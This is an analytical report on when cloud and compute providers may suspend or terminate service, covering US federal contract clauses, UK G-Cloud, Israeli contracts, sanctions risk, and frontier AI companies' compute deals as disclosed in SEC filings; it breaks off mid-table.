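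GSA set these terms in advance to save legal work. According to its final rule in the Federal Register (2018), lawyers need to negotiate only the objectionable terms that the clause doesn't already cover.

Paragraph (m) of the FAR clause makes a contractor that defaults liable for "any and all rights and remedies provided by law", but the supplier's agreement takes precedence over that paragraph, and it caps damages and excludes liability for most losses. An agency that AWS wrongly suspended would have a strong contract claim but might recover little money. The agency could also terminate for cause, which a provider with a large federal business would want to avoid because agencies have to report such terminations in a government-wide contractor database.

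Because paragraph (w) bars automatic renewal, a subscription lapses unless an authorised official renews it. An agency that is safe from suspension can therefore still lose its service by overlooking an expiry date.

The clause also does not cover every federal purchase. An agency that uses its own contract instead of GSA's has only the FAR clause unless it adds similar wording. Where a reseller holds the GSA contract, the agency should get written confirmation that the cloud provider has accepted paragraph (w), since the provider can shut off the service and may not have signed anything with the government.

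### What the 2025–26 rewrite changed

In April 2025 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the federal purchasing rules through Executive Order 14275. Agencies began using the new text before formal rulemaking, as "deviations" (authorised departures from the published regulation). The Pentagon has used the new rules on commercial purchases since 1 February 2026, under its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12*.

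The government keeps its main powers in the copy that the Department of Energy (2026) published in May. It can still terminate for convenience, and the contractor must still perform during a dispute. Before terminating for cause, the government must now send a notice giving the contractor a chance to cure, unless the cause is late delivery.

A smaller edit to the order of precedence may help agencies. The old version expressly placed software licence agreements among the addenda, in fourth place, while the new one mentions only "addenda". An agency that attaches a provider's agreement as an ordinary exhibit can argue that it now ranks seventh, below the termination paragraph. The provider would cite section 12.107 of the *FAR Overhaul*, under which the licence should still be in an addendum. The agency is safest if the order it places states where the provider's agreement ranks.

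The rewritten rules also let contracting officers tailor the clause to customary commercial practice, except for the paragraphs that implement statutes. Those include the paragraph on disputes but not the provisions on termination. A provider with enough bargaining power could therefore ask an agency to give up termination for convenience, perhaps in return for a discount, but could not negotiate away its duty to keep working during a dispute.

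GSA is replacing its acquisition regulation one part at a time. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) instructs GSA's contracting staff to follow each rewritten part instead of the published one. For existing contracts, the contracting officer decides whether to adopt the changes.

This piecemeal approach has left some paragraph references out of date. The version of GSA's override clause displayed in June 2026 still cites paragraph (d) for disputes, but in the new FAR text that paragraph covers contract changes. The clause also replaces paragraph (s), which used to set the order of precedence and now deals with unauthorised obligations, so a contract that combined the two texts without correction would contain two orders of precedence. A provider would gain little from the mistake, because the headings make the intended meaning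 clear enough and paragraph (w) separately states that it prevails over the supplier's agreement. A contracting officer should still correct it before signing.

### The 2026 clause on AI

GSA went further in a draft clause for AI purchases, which it published in March 2026 amid the dispute that led the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have applied to any contract for AI capabilities. According to the law firm Baker Botts, it would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose" and would have overridden the provider's terms of service.

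Under paragraph (w), a provider must keep serving an agency that violates the AUP, but it can still bring a claim. The licence in the March draft would have permitted any lawful use whatever the AUP said, so such a use would not have been a breach and the provider would have had no claim over it.

GSA pulled back from the lawful-use licence after industry objected. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes this change in the June draft. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final clause and doesn't mention such a licence. GSA issued the final text as another deviation, effective from 19 October 2026.

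The clause now applies when the government buys a large language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and government data passes through it. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) confirms that the clause still takes precedence over conflicting terms of service and click-through agreements. But without the licence, fewer provider terms will conflict with it. If a provider's AUP forbids a use that the GSA clause doesn't address, the provider can argue that its ban still applies.

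The final clause lets the government suspend its use of the model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed this only until the contractor dealt with performance issues. If the government terminates a contractor for cause, the contractor may also have to pay decommissioning costs of up to 25 per cent of the order's value. According to Will, GSA expects to follow the deviation with formal rulemaking and public comment, so these terms may change again.

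### Section 11.12 and the government credit card

Section 11.12 of AWS's standard agreement gives the US government the same rights and restrictions as any other customer. If those terms fail to meet the government's needs or are inconsistent "in any respect" with federal law, the user must stop using the services immediately.

Read literally, this would require many federal users to stop using the service on the first day, because AWS's standard agreement requires arbitration and makes the customer cover AWS's losses from third-party claims. GSA's clause solves the same problem by amending the terms so that the agency can keep using the service. Where both texts apply, GSA's should prevail, because a duty to stop is inconsistent with it.

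Section 11.12 matters most where no such rule applies. Suppose a researcher at a federal laboratory opens an AWS account with a government purchase card. Such small purchases, called micro-purchases, don't require written contract clauses under the *FAR Overhaul*. Only the paragraph on unauthorised obligations applies automatically, and it strikes out the promise to cover AWS's losses but doesn't address suspension. The laboratory might have little more protection against a cutoff than a private start-up, even if its parent department has an excellent contract with AWS. The laboratory should move the account onto that contract before anything important depends on it.

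### Britain's G-Cloud

British public bodies buy many of their cloud services through G-Cloud, a series of framework agreements. Each supplier publishes its services and its own terms in an online catalogue. To buy services, a public body signs a "call-off contract" that the government drafts.

Google Cloud's October 2025 terms appear under a listing for the latest round, G-Cloud 15. The table compares them with the call-off contract that the Crown Commercial Service, a government buying agency, published in 2024 for the previous round, G-Cloud 14. A buyer under G-Cloud 15 should check that round's call-off contract for changes.

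| | Google's filed terms | G-Cloud 14 call-off contract |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the contract without a reason | Either side, with 30 days' notice from Google | Buyer only |
| Time to cure a material breach | 30 days | 15 working days |
| Late payment | Immediate suspension | A warning and 5 working days to pay, then termination on the notice in the order form |
| AUP violation | Suspension after 24 hours, or at once under section 4.2 | No express rule |

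The call-off contract takes precedence over the supplier's terms. The model order form requires at least 90 working days' notice, or more than four months, to end the contract over unpaid bills. Suspending a council the day after a missed payment would defeat that rule, so supplier terms that allow this conflict with the call-off contract, and the council should prevail.

Suspension for violating the acceptable use policy (AUP) is a harder question, because ranking the contract documents only settles conflicts between them. The call-off contract lets the buyer suspend it in some circumstances but gives the supplier no general power to do so. A buyer would argue that this omission is deliberate, since the supplier has promised to provide the service for the whole term. A supplier would reply that its filed terms fill the gap, and that the government accepted them by allowing it to file them.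 The supplier's argument seems strong for an emergency such as an intrusion, but weaker for an ordinary violation that it could pursue as a material breach, which would give the buyer three weeks to fix the problem.

Buying through a reseller leaves a larger gap in a customer's protection, because the Google Cloud terms generally bind the reseller's customers too. If the council signed its call-off contract with a reseller, the government's order of precedence binds the reseller but not Google. Google could suspend the council under section 4.2, and the council would have a claim only against the reseller, which can't restore the service.

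The call-off contract also overrides AWS's 2022 wording that puts its Service Terms above a negotiated agreement, because that wording is itself a supplier term. The wording could still take effect in a separate agreement signed directly with AWS.

### Project Nimbus

Israel appears to have obtained a stronger promise than either of these governments, although the contract is secret. In 2021 it chose Google and Amazon for Project Nimbus, a cloud programme worth about $1.2 billion for ministries, the military and other state bodies.

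The Times of Israel reported in May 2021 that, according to an Israeli finance ministry lawyer, the tender requirements barred the companies from shutting off services under pressure from a boycott. The companies also couldn't deny service to particular government bodies.

In October 2025 The Guardian and the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, citing leaked finance ministry documents, that Google and Amazon are not allowed to suspend or restrict Israel's access even if its use breaks their terms of service. The reported exceptions are narrow, such as copyright infringement and resale of the technology. A company that cut Israel off would reportedly face financial penalties and a claim for breach of contract.

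The same reports described a secret signal the companies would use to alert Israel when a foreign court ordered them to hand over the country's data and forbade them to disclose the order. Both companies denied evading their legal obligations, and Israel's finance ministry denied that it makes companies break the law. These denials mainly concern the signal and don't settle whether the ban on suspension exists.

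Google has long said that its terms of service and AUP apply to Nimbus, and that the contract isn't aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work. That could be true even if the leaked account is accurate. A contract can prohibit a use while denying the provider the usual means of enforcement, as GSA's paragraph (w) does for American agencies. Google could then object to a breach, and perhaps claim damages, but would have to keep the service running.

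The public evidence for the ban is fairly good, since an official's statement from 2021 and documents leaked in 2025 agree. But neither company has published the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether it allows a brief suspension to stop a cyberattack, how large the penalties are, or which version of each company's acceptable use policy applies.

### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

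Microsoft lost the Nimbus tender but sold cloud services to Israel's defence ministry. In May 2025 it described this as a standard commercial relationship, subject to its terms of service and AI code of conduct.

In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure to store recordings of huge numbers of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Much of the material was reportedly in a data centre in the Netherlands. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to help it investigate.

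On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some services used by a unit in the defence ministry. Smith wrote that Microsoft doesn't provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, which its standard terms prohibit. Microsoft's review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

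Smith also said that Microsoft had not looked at the ministry's content, because of its privacy commitments to customers, and had relied on its own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages. Microsoft therefore acted without checking the files to confirm what the unit had stored. The public evidence about the recordings comes mainly from journalists' sources and leaked documents.

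Microsoft ended only specific subscriptions, including storage and AI services, and said its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. This narrow cutoff matches the "reasonably necessary" limit in the Product Terms. An Israeli security official told reporters that the decision did not damage the military's operations.

One reason may be that the unit had time to prepare. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August story, well before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to use AWS instead. Amazon didn't comment. If the report is right, being able to copy its data quickly protected the unit better than its contract did.

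Microsoft hasn't published the ministry's contract or the full findings of the review. It also hasn't disclosed which clause it used, how much notice it gave, or whether the ministry had a chance to correct the violation. Still, this arrangement and Nimbus seem to have produced opposite results with the same state. The most likely contractual explanation is that only Nimbus removed the provider's power to enforce its AUP. Public pressure may also have mattered, since Microsoft faced protests from its employees.

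### When the provider's home government gives the order

A provider's promise never to suspend service does not bind the government of the provider's home country. AWS, Microsoft, Google and Oracle are American companies, and the United States can forbid them to serve a foreign customer through sanctions or export controls. A provider that continued the service to honour its contract would then be breaking the law.

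The customer would probably get no compensation from an American court. Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, under which a company is not liable for complying with an order in good faith. A court in the customer's own country might decide differently and award damages against the provider's local subsidiary. The servers would still be off after such an award, and the subsidiary might depend on its American parent for software, staff and security updates.

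The US government could order Google and Amazon to withdraw their services from Israel. Even the reported terms of Nimbus, Israel's cloud contract with the two companies, couldn't prevent this, though Israel might collect a penalty afterwards. American agencies don't face this risk, because their provider's home government is also the customer.

The risk became real for Europeans in 2025. In February, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to a Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official being disconnected, and that it had never suspended its services to the court as a whole.

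Public reports don't establish who decided to disconnect the account or whether the sanctions strictly required it. This uncertainty matters to a customer drafting a contract, because sanctions on one official can disrupt an institution's work even if no government orders the provider to cut the institution off. In October 2025 Handelsblatt reported that the court planned to replace its Microsoft office software with openDesk, a German open-source product.

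### Pledges to European governments

Microsoft made the clearest contractual pledge. In April 2025 Smith announced that if any government ordered Microsoft to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe, it would "promptly and vigorously" contest the order by all available legal means, including in court. Microsoft promised to write this pledge into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, and to make it binding on the parent company and its subsidiaries.

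Microsoft's pledge offers more than AWS's standard agreement, which lets AWS terminate to comply with a mere government request. A European ministry with the pledge in its contract could claim a breach if Microsoft complied with a government's demand without contesting it.

However, Microsoft's pledge to sue doesn't guarantee that the service would keep running. If the US government issued an order with immediate effect, Microsoft could sue the next day but would have to comply unless a judge suspended the order. American judges are often reluctant to do that when the president cites national security. The pledge also refers to cloud operations in Europe, so sanctions on one person, as in Khan's case, might not trigger it. It also might not cover an international court or a city council, since neither is a national government.

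Microsoft's second promise was to arrange for European partners to keep services running if it lost the case and a court required it to stop. It also said it would store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give those partners the legal right to use them. This promise is more valuable than the first if it works. But the partners would have to run an enormous system without Microsoft's engineers, and a broad sanctions order might forbid Microsoft from helping them with the handover. A government relying on this arrangement should ask to see the partners rehearse it.

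AWS has relied more on the structure of its business. It opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026 under separate European companies, with staff in the EU. AWS says the cloud can keep running if disconnected from the rest of the world, and that authorised European staff have independent access to a copy of the source code they need to maintain it. These measures would help against a severed cable or an instruction that the local managers could lawfully refuse. But Amazon still owns the European companies, and American sanctions law can reach a foreign subsidiary through its parent.

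Google offers some governments cloud services over which it has less control. In France, it supplies technology to S3NS, a cloud company that the defence group Thales controls. It also sells an "air-gapped" version of its cloud, which runs in the customer's own facilities with no connection to Google or the internet. Google can't switch off an air-gapped system remotely, whatever its contract or its government requires. It could still stop sending updates and spare parts, but the customer would have months to find a replacement, whereas a ministry on the ordinary public cloud might have hours.

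## What frontier AI companies' compute contracts say

Unlike governments, which can write their own purchasing terms, AI developers have to negotiate theirs. Anthropic and OpenAI are frontier tenants, meaning they develop the most capable AI models and rent computing capacity worth billions of dollars a year. Most of what outsiders know about their contracts comes from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), especially the prospectuses companies file before first selling shares to the public.

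SpaceX, which runs an AI business alongside its rockets and satellites, published its prospectus in May 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 26 October, and the company updated it a week later in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The table gives the sums and exits from these filings as of 2 November, along with SpaceX's contract with Google, in which Google is the customer. (Anthropic amended its prospectus again on 10 November.)

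| Supplier and customer | Sum | Term | Who may end it, and why | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX and Anthropic, June 2026 terms | $1.25 billion a month | To May 2029 | Either side, without a reason, after three months | 90 days |
| SpaceX and Anthropic, October 2026 terms | Up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery | Into 2029 | Either side, without a reason, after first periods ending in January and March 2027 | 90 days |
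| Google and Anthropic | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic, for Google's uncured serious breach | Cure period not reported |
| Amazon and Anthropic | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic, for Amazon's uncured material breach | Cure period not reported |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic, for Microsoft's uncured breach; for undelivered capacity, that part only | Cure period not reported |
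| SpaceX and Google | $920 million a month | October 2026 to June 2029 | Either side after 31 December 2026; Google sooner for late delivery | 90 days; one month's grace for late delivery |

### A supplier that can take its chips back

Anthropic rents Nvidia chips in SpaceX's Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. When it announced the deal on 6 May 2026, it disclosed the capacity, more than 220,000 chips, but not the price or length. SpaceX disclosed both two weeks later in its prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026, and either party may terminate on 90 days' notice.

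Press reports typically gave the contract's total value, as in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), which also mentioned the notice period. The $45 billion total assumes three years of payments at $1.25 billion a month. If either side can leave on 90 days' notice, the contract secures only about $3.8 billion of payments and three months of computing at any one time.

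SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, then described the company's deal with Anthropic in a post on X as a "180-day lease with 90-day notice mutual cancellation thereafter". Four days later, on 1 June, SpaceX filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). According to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, the deal as described in the amended prospectus allowed notice only after "the initial three-month period".

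The two descriptions are consistent if Musk's 180 days include the notice period, since three months plus 90 days is about 180 days. The contract, which dates from 3 May, could then have ended at the start of November. Taken literally, Musk's version would have added the 90 days to the 180 and bound both sides until late January 2027. The prospectus is more reliable because lawyers checked it for SpaceX and the SEC reviewed it.

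In a post that Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* quotes, Musk also explained why SpaceX wanted a short contract: "if compute gets super tight I said we might need it back". SpaceX trains its own Grok models in the same data centres, so Anthropic was renting from a competitor that had openly reserved the right to reclaim the machines.

By October, the two companies had amended the deal several times. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares their filings. Under the amended terms, Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion under two main agreements, and expected the combined fee to reach about $3.1 billion a month in December. Neither company may cancel one agreement before January 2027 or the other before March 2027. After those dates, as before, either party may end the agreement with 90 days' written notice.

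The prospectus gives months rather than exact dates, so the earliest end dates are ranges. A notice in January 2027 would end the first agreement between 1 April and 1 May, and a notice in March would end the second between 30 May and 29 June. Even if Anthropic paid the full combined fee from 1 December to 29 June, it would pay about $21.6 billion, less than a fifth of the headline sum.

The amendments gave Anthropic several months of certainty. After that, it still gets at most 90 days' notice. That is three times what AWS gives a small business on its standard terms, but very little time to replace several hundred thousand chips.

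### Why nobody can read the contract

The SEC's rule on filing material contracts exempts those made in the ordinary course of business, unless the company is "substantially dependent" on them. On 29 May the SEC's staff asked SpaceX what consideration it had given to filing the Anthropic agreement.

SpaceX replied that it didn't have to file because it wasn't substantially dependent on Anthropic. It argued that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models, and that a contract either party could end on 90 days' notice was inconsistent with dependence.

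The first argument has some force while AI chips are scarce. The second is weaker, because a supplier with one large customer depends on that customer whether or not it can leave next month, and arguably depends on it more if it can. The contract, at $15 billion a year, was also large compared with SpaceX's total 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, one unnamed customer brought in 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue, or about $5 billion. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that the customer was Anthropic.

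SpaceX cites the short notice period as a reason to keep the rest of the contract private, so people studying suspension cannot see any terms it has on acceptable use, emergencies or liability.

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the 33 exhibits filed with Anthropic's October prospectus, and none is a contract under which Google, Amazon, Microsoft or SpaceX supplies cloud computing. The exhibits include financing agreements with AWS, Google and the chip company Broadcom, a bank credit agreement, two office leases and a lease of chips.

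Anthropic also redacted parts of the commercial agreements it did file, including prices for groups of chips, the revenue targets attached to Google's funding and the capacity targets attached to Amazon's. Snap redacted its deadlines in 2017 but filed the clauses around them, so outsiders can study its protection against suspension in far more detail than Anthropic's.

A search for a termination clause needs to cover both companies' filings, because a supplier's filings can reveal a contract that its customer's filings leave out. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus of 10 November with its partners' filings from that year and found 18 relationships, only four of which both sides named. Akamai, for example, disclosed its relationship with Anthropic, which has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, but Anthropic's prospectus doesn't name Akamai.

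### What Anthropic owes three cloud providers

Anthropic has much less freedom to leave its three largest cloud providers. In *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, Sean (2026) calculates from the November amendment that Anthropic must spend at least $276.2 billion with Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. That is about 31 per cent of the $895.4 billion Anthropic has committed in total to computing and infrastructure.

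Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google rose by $6.8 billion in a week. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) gives the October minimum as $114.5 billion, and the November amendment raised it to $121.3 billion. Neither figure includes a further purchase of computing on Google's own chips between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for this, but left it out of its table of commitments because the amount depends on how much capacity arrives and on what terms.

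*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the October text, which says Anthropic owes the minimums "regardless of actual usage". The Google and Amazon contracts enforce this with a true-up, a payment that covers any shortfall. If Anthropic bought only $100 billion of services from Amazon by April 2036, it would owe the remaining $10 billion, subject to some adjustments and exceptions.

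Anthropic's own customers have not made comparable commitments. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of them can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn. If demand fell sharply, Anthropic's bills from the cloud providers would not fall to match.

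So far the company can pay. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, and it expects to owe $69.8 billion on all its commitments in the 12 months from the end of September 2026. The amount due is slightly more than a year of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

### When the three providers could leave

Zinner and Sean describe when Anthropic can end these contracts. Neither reports that the provider can end or suspend them, but the contracts may still allow it.

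Sean calls the Amazon contract "non-cancellable" unless Amazon commits an uncured material breach. The word most likely describes Anthropic's commitment to spend, since a supplier would be unlikely to agree to keep serving a customer that had stopped paying. If so, Amazon's own rights to end the contract would be in clauses that the summary doesn't cover.

Those clauses probably resemble those other large customers have negotiated. Lyft, which committed $300 million, got AWS to give up its right to terminate for convenience for more than three years. A customer that commits $110 billion would probably want the same, and AWS has little reason to refuse, because it wants the money for the whole ten years. AWS almost certainly keeps the right to terminate for non-payment or where the law forbids the service.

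Suspension terms are harder to guess. Even Snap had to let Google suspend its service in an emergency. Unless Anthropic's contract with Amazon gives its own terms precedence over AWS's Service Terms, some of AWS's standard suspension powers may still apply.

### Why take-or-pay doesn't bind the seller

The $110 billion in the Amazon contract is the amount the buyer has promised to pay. Other clauses determine what the supplier has promised.

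Take-or-pay clauses became common in natural gas contracts, where producers drilled expensive wells relying on a pipeline company's promise to pay for a set volume. The buyer could perform the contract by taking the gas or by paying without taking it. American courts have generally treated the payment as performance rather than as a penalty for breach, so a buyer can't avoid it by showing that the seller lost less than the payment.

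A seller normally has to make the goods available before it can collect payment, so a cloud provider that permanently shut off the machines and kept sending invoices would have a weak claim. This rule protects the customer's money, but a frontier AI company in the middle of a training run needs the machines. If the contract also lets the provider terminate on 90 days' notice, the provider can do so without breaching it. The customer then stops paying but has to find other chips.

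A temporary suspension can be worse than termination because the payments may continue. A developer that has promised to pay $12 billion a year, or $1 billion a month, might have its account suspended for 30 days over a suspected violation of the supplier's acceptable-use policy. AWS's standard terms allow it to bill customers for a period of suspension. If the developer's negotiated contract uses the same rule, the developer owes the $1 billion. If the contract instead treats suspended capacity as unavailable, the minimum payment should fall by that amount.

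A buyer that wants the supplier to match its commitment therefore needs more than the limits on termination and suspension that other large customers negotiate. It also needs the supplier to promise a stated capacity by a stated date, and to reduce the minimum for any time the machines are off. One can't tell from the $276.2 billion figure which of these terms Anthropic obtained, apart from one right about late delivery.

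Under its contract with Anthropic, Microsoft will deliver capacity in separate blocks, or tranches, and Anthropic may cancel any tranche that Microsoft doesn't deliver. Google has a stronger right in its contract with SpaceX, which required SpaceX to provide about 110,000 chips by 30 September 2026. If SpaceX missed that date by more than a month, Google could terminate the contract or take fewer chips for a lower fee. Both rights spare the customer from paying for missing chips, but the customer still has to do without them.

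### The $213.8 billion that may never arrive

Some of Anthropic's suppliers haven't yet secured the facilities or financing to serve it. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the November amendment, under which about $213.8 billion of commitments is subject to "exercisable termination rights or contingent conditions prior to commencement". The conditions include whether the other company can obtain financing, facilities or regulatory approval.

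This sum is part of the $895.4 billion. It combines the risk that someone uses a termination right to end an existing contract with the risk that a condition fails and the service never starts. In the quoted passage, Anthropic doesn't divide the sum between the two risks or identify who holds the termination rights.

The conditions vary by supplier:

- If the cloud company Lambda can't secure a lease on its facility, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to it ends.
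- Nscale, another cloud company, has to use its "best efforts" to obtain financing.
- Anthropic's purchase from the chip maker AMD depends on agreed terms for pricing, financing and capacity.

Anthropic warned investors that if its suppliers lose their financing, capacity may be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". Any of these could happen without the supplier alleging any wrongdoing by Anthropic. A supplier's failed loan can leave a developer without the chips it needs in a particular month, just as a termination notice can.

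Anthropic expects to pay only about $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion by the end of September 2027. The SpaceX agreements can end months before then. SpaceX's fees are about $3.1 billion a month, so those for June to September 2027 alone would come to $12.4 billion, and the $4.3 billion can't include them in full. The conditional figure therefore seems to leave out at least some of the computing that Anthropic could lose on 90 days' notice.

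Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop SpaceX first once Anthropic's own long-term capacity arrives, because short-term computing costs it considerably more. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter and has told investors that it intends to replace that computing. The plan is plausible if the new capacity arrives on time. If it arrives late, SpaceX's right to end the contract becomes more valuable to SpaceX and more dangerous to Anthropic, because every other supplier is likely to be short of chips too.

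### Suppliers that also own and finance the customer

Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic, which rents their machines. Google bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and promised to invest up to $20 billion more if certain conditions are met. Amazon bought about $5.0 billion in April and promised up to $15 billion more.

A supplier that has invested in Anthropic would damage its own investment by cutting the company off, so it has a reason to negotiate first. But the investments don't remove any contractual right to suspend, and they put a second form of pressure on Anthropic. Google may defer funding that depends on Anthropic's revenue targets. Amazon releases its money $5 billion at a time as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity under their commercial agreements. If Amazon suspended a large part of that capacity,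 Anthropic might miss a target and also lose access to the next $5 billion.

Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older loans to Anthropic. When they fall due, Amazon can deduct the amount from payments it owes Anthropic. This right, known as set-off, gives Amazon less need to threaten a suspension over that debt.

An Anthropic subsidiary leases chips from Broadcom, which has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent in notes, or written promises to pay later. The notes normally carry 9 per cent interest, but those issued during what the agreement calls a Breach Period carry 13 per cent. On $1 billion of rent paid in notes, the higher rate adds $40 million in interest in the first year. Paying the higher rate is a milder consequence of a breach than losing the chips, although it doesn't by itself rule out other remedies.

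### OpenAI's contracts

OpenAI is a private company, so its suppliers' filings are the best source on its contracts. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out Nvidia chips, disclosed three agreements in 2025 under which OpenAI would pay up to about $22.4 billion. The first, for $11.9 billion, runs to October 2030.

CoreWeave describes its long-term contracts as take-or-pay, but it has warned investors that late delivery could let customers leave. In November 2025 it told investors that an outside developer was late in finishing a data centre, and that the affected customer, which it didn't name, had agreed to move the delivery dates and keep the full value of the contract. A customer that needs chips will often prefer late ones to none, so it may use its right to leave mainly as a bargaining tool.

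Cerebras, which makes its own AI chips, valued its agreement with OpenAI at more than $20 billion in its April 2026 prospectus. OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion, so the customer is the supplier's creditor, the reverse of Anthropic's position with Amazon. A supplier would be cautious about cutting off a customer to which it owed that much.

Companies have published the least detail about their largest compute contracts. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI would buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over about five years. OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Microsoft in October, and $38 billion from AWS over seven years in November. OpenAI and Amazon expanded their deal by $100 billion in February 2026. The Microsoft and Amazon announcements gave no termination terms.

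Oracle's quarterly reports give indirect evidence of its contract terms. They include its remaining performance obligations, the revenue under signed contracts that it hasn't yet earned. Accounting rules generally exclude from this figure sales that a customer could cancel without a substantial penalty, so a large total suggests that Oracle's customers can't leave freely. The total gives almost no information about when Oracle may suspend a customer. Oracle's standard agreement doesn't let it end an order without a reason, and OpenAI probably had little cause to accept weaker protection.

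### When Microsoft is the customer

Microsoft rents computing capacity from smaller companies, and the terms it obtains show what a customer with great bargaining power asks for.

In September 2025 Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, disclosed a contract to supply Microsoft with about $17.4 billion of capacity through 2031 from a data centre in New Jersey. If Nebius delivers a block of capacity late and can't offer a substitute, Microsoft may end that part of the contract. In November IREN, an Australian company, disclosed a five-year contract with Microsoft worth about $9.7 billion. Microsoft agreed to prepay 20 per cent, and it may terminate the contract if IREN misses the delivery dates.

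Microsoft may already have used such rights. The Financial Times reported in March 2025 that Microsoft had dropped some agreements with CoreWeave over late delivery. CoreWeave denied that any customer had cancelled a contract, and the two accounts are hard to reconcile without seeing the contracts.

Anthropic can cancel undelivered tranches much as Microsoft can with Nebius, so Microsoft has given a customer roughly the same right it demands from a supplier. Sean reports that Microsoft told investors in late October 2026 that some of the chips it rents from other companies were running late. If Microsoft had planned to use those chips for Anthropic, one supplier's delay could let Microsoft cancel its purchase and Anthropic cancel part of its own. Anthropic would owe nothing for the canceled part, but it would be short of chips because of a supplier it had no contract with.

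### What lenders want from the termination clause

Many of these suppliers borrow to build. Nebius planned to pay for part of its new capacity with debt secured on the Microsoft contract. CoreWeave puts chips and customer contracts into subsidiaries that borrow against both. In July 2025 it borrowed $2.6 billion to buy equipment for its OpenAI work.

Chips lose value quickly, so a supplier's lender relies mainly on the customer's payments. Consider a supplier that borrows $7 billion to serve a customer that will pay $2 billion a year for five years. If the customer left after the first year, the supplier would lose $8 billion of expected revenue and the lender would be left with used chips. The lender will therefore press the supplier to refuse the customer any right to terminate for convenience and to insist on take-or-pay, even though such rigid minimums worry a frontier AI customer's shareholders.

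Lenders in this kind of project also often ask for a direct agreement with the customer. This requires a customer that wants to terminate over the supplier's breach to notify the lender too, and to give it extra time to fix the problem or find a replacement supplier. A frontier AI company whose contract gives the supplier 30 days to fix a breach might then have to wait 90 days or more before it could terminate.

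Some of these demands help the customer. Loan agreements commonly forbid the borrower to end or weaken an important customer contract without the lender's consent. In the example above, the supplier would need its lender's consent to drop the customer after a year and rent the chips to someone else at a higher price. The lender is unlikely to block a suspension for unpaid bills, however, because it wants those bills paid.

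The same loan can put a tenant's service at risk even if the tenant does everything its contract requires, because the lender may seize the chips if the supplier defaults. The tenant can ask the lender to promise that the tenant may keep using the machines as long as it keeps paying. Property lawyers call this non-disturbance.

SpaceX, by contrast, also earns money from rocket launches and from Starlink, its satellite internet service, which may explain its unusual terms. In October 2026 Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. A supplier that can borrow against its other businesses doesn't need to show lenders a fixed three-year customer, so it can keep a 90-day exit for itself. Suppliers that depend on project loans are more likely to give Anthropic a long commitment, but also more likely to fail to deliver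 if the financing falls through.

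## How much power to cut off a frontier AI company remains

SpaceX can end its contracts with Anthropic without giving a reason, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft probably can't. A provider with that right needs other grounds, such as a violation, an emergency or a government order, only if it wants to act before the notice period runs out.

The table lists the possible grounds for a cutoff. "Disclosed" means a company's filing states the term. "Inferred" means the judgement is based on standard terms, other large customers' contracts or general law. "Unknown" means the public evidence doesn't support a judgement.

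| Ground | SpaceX | Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
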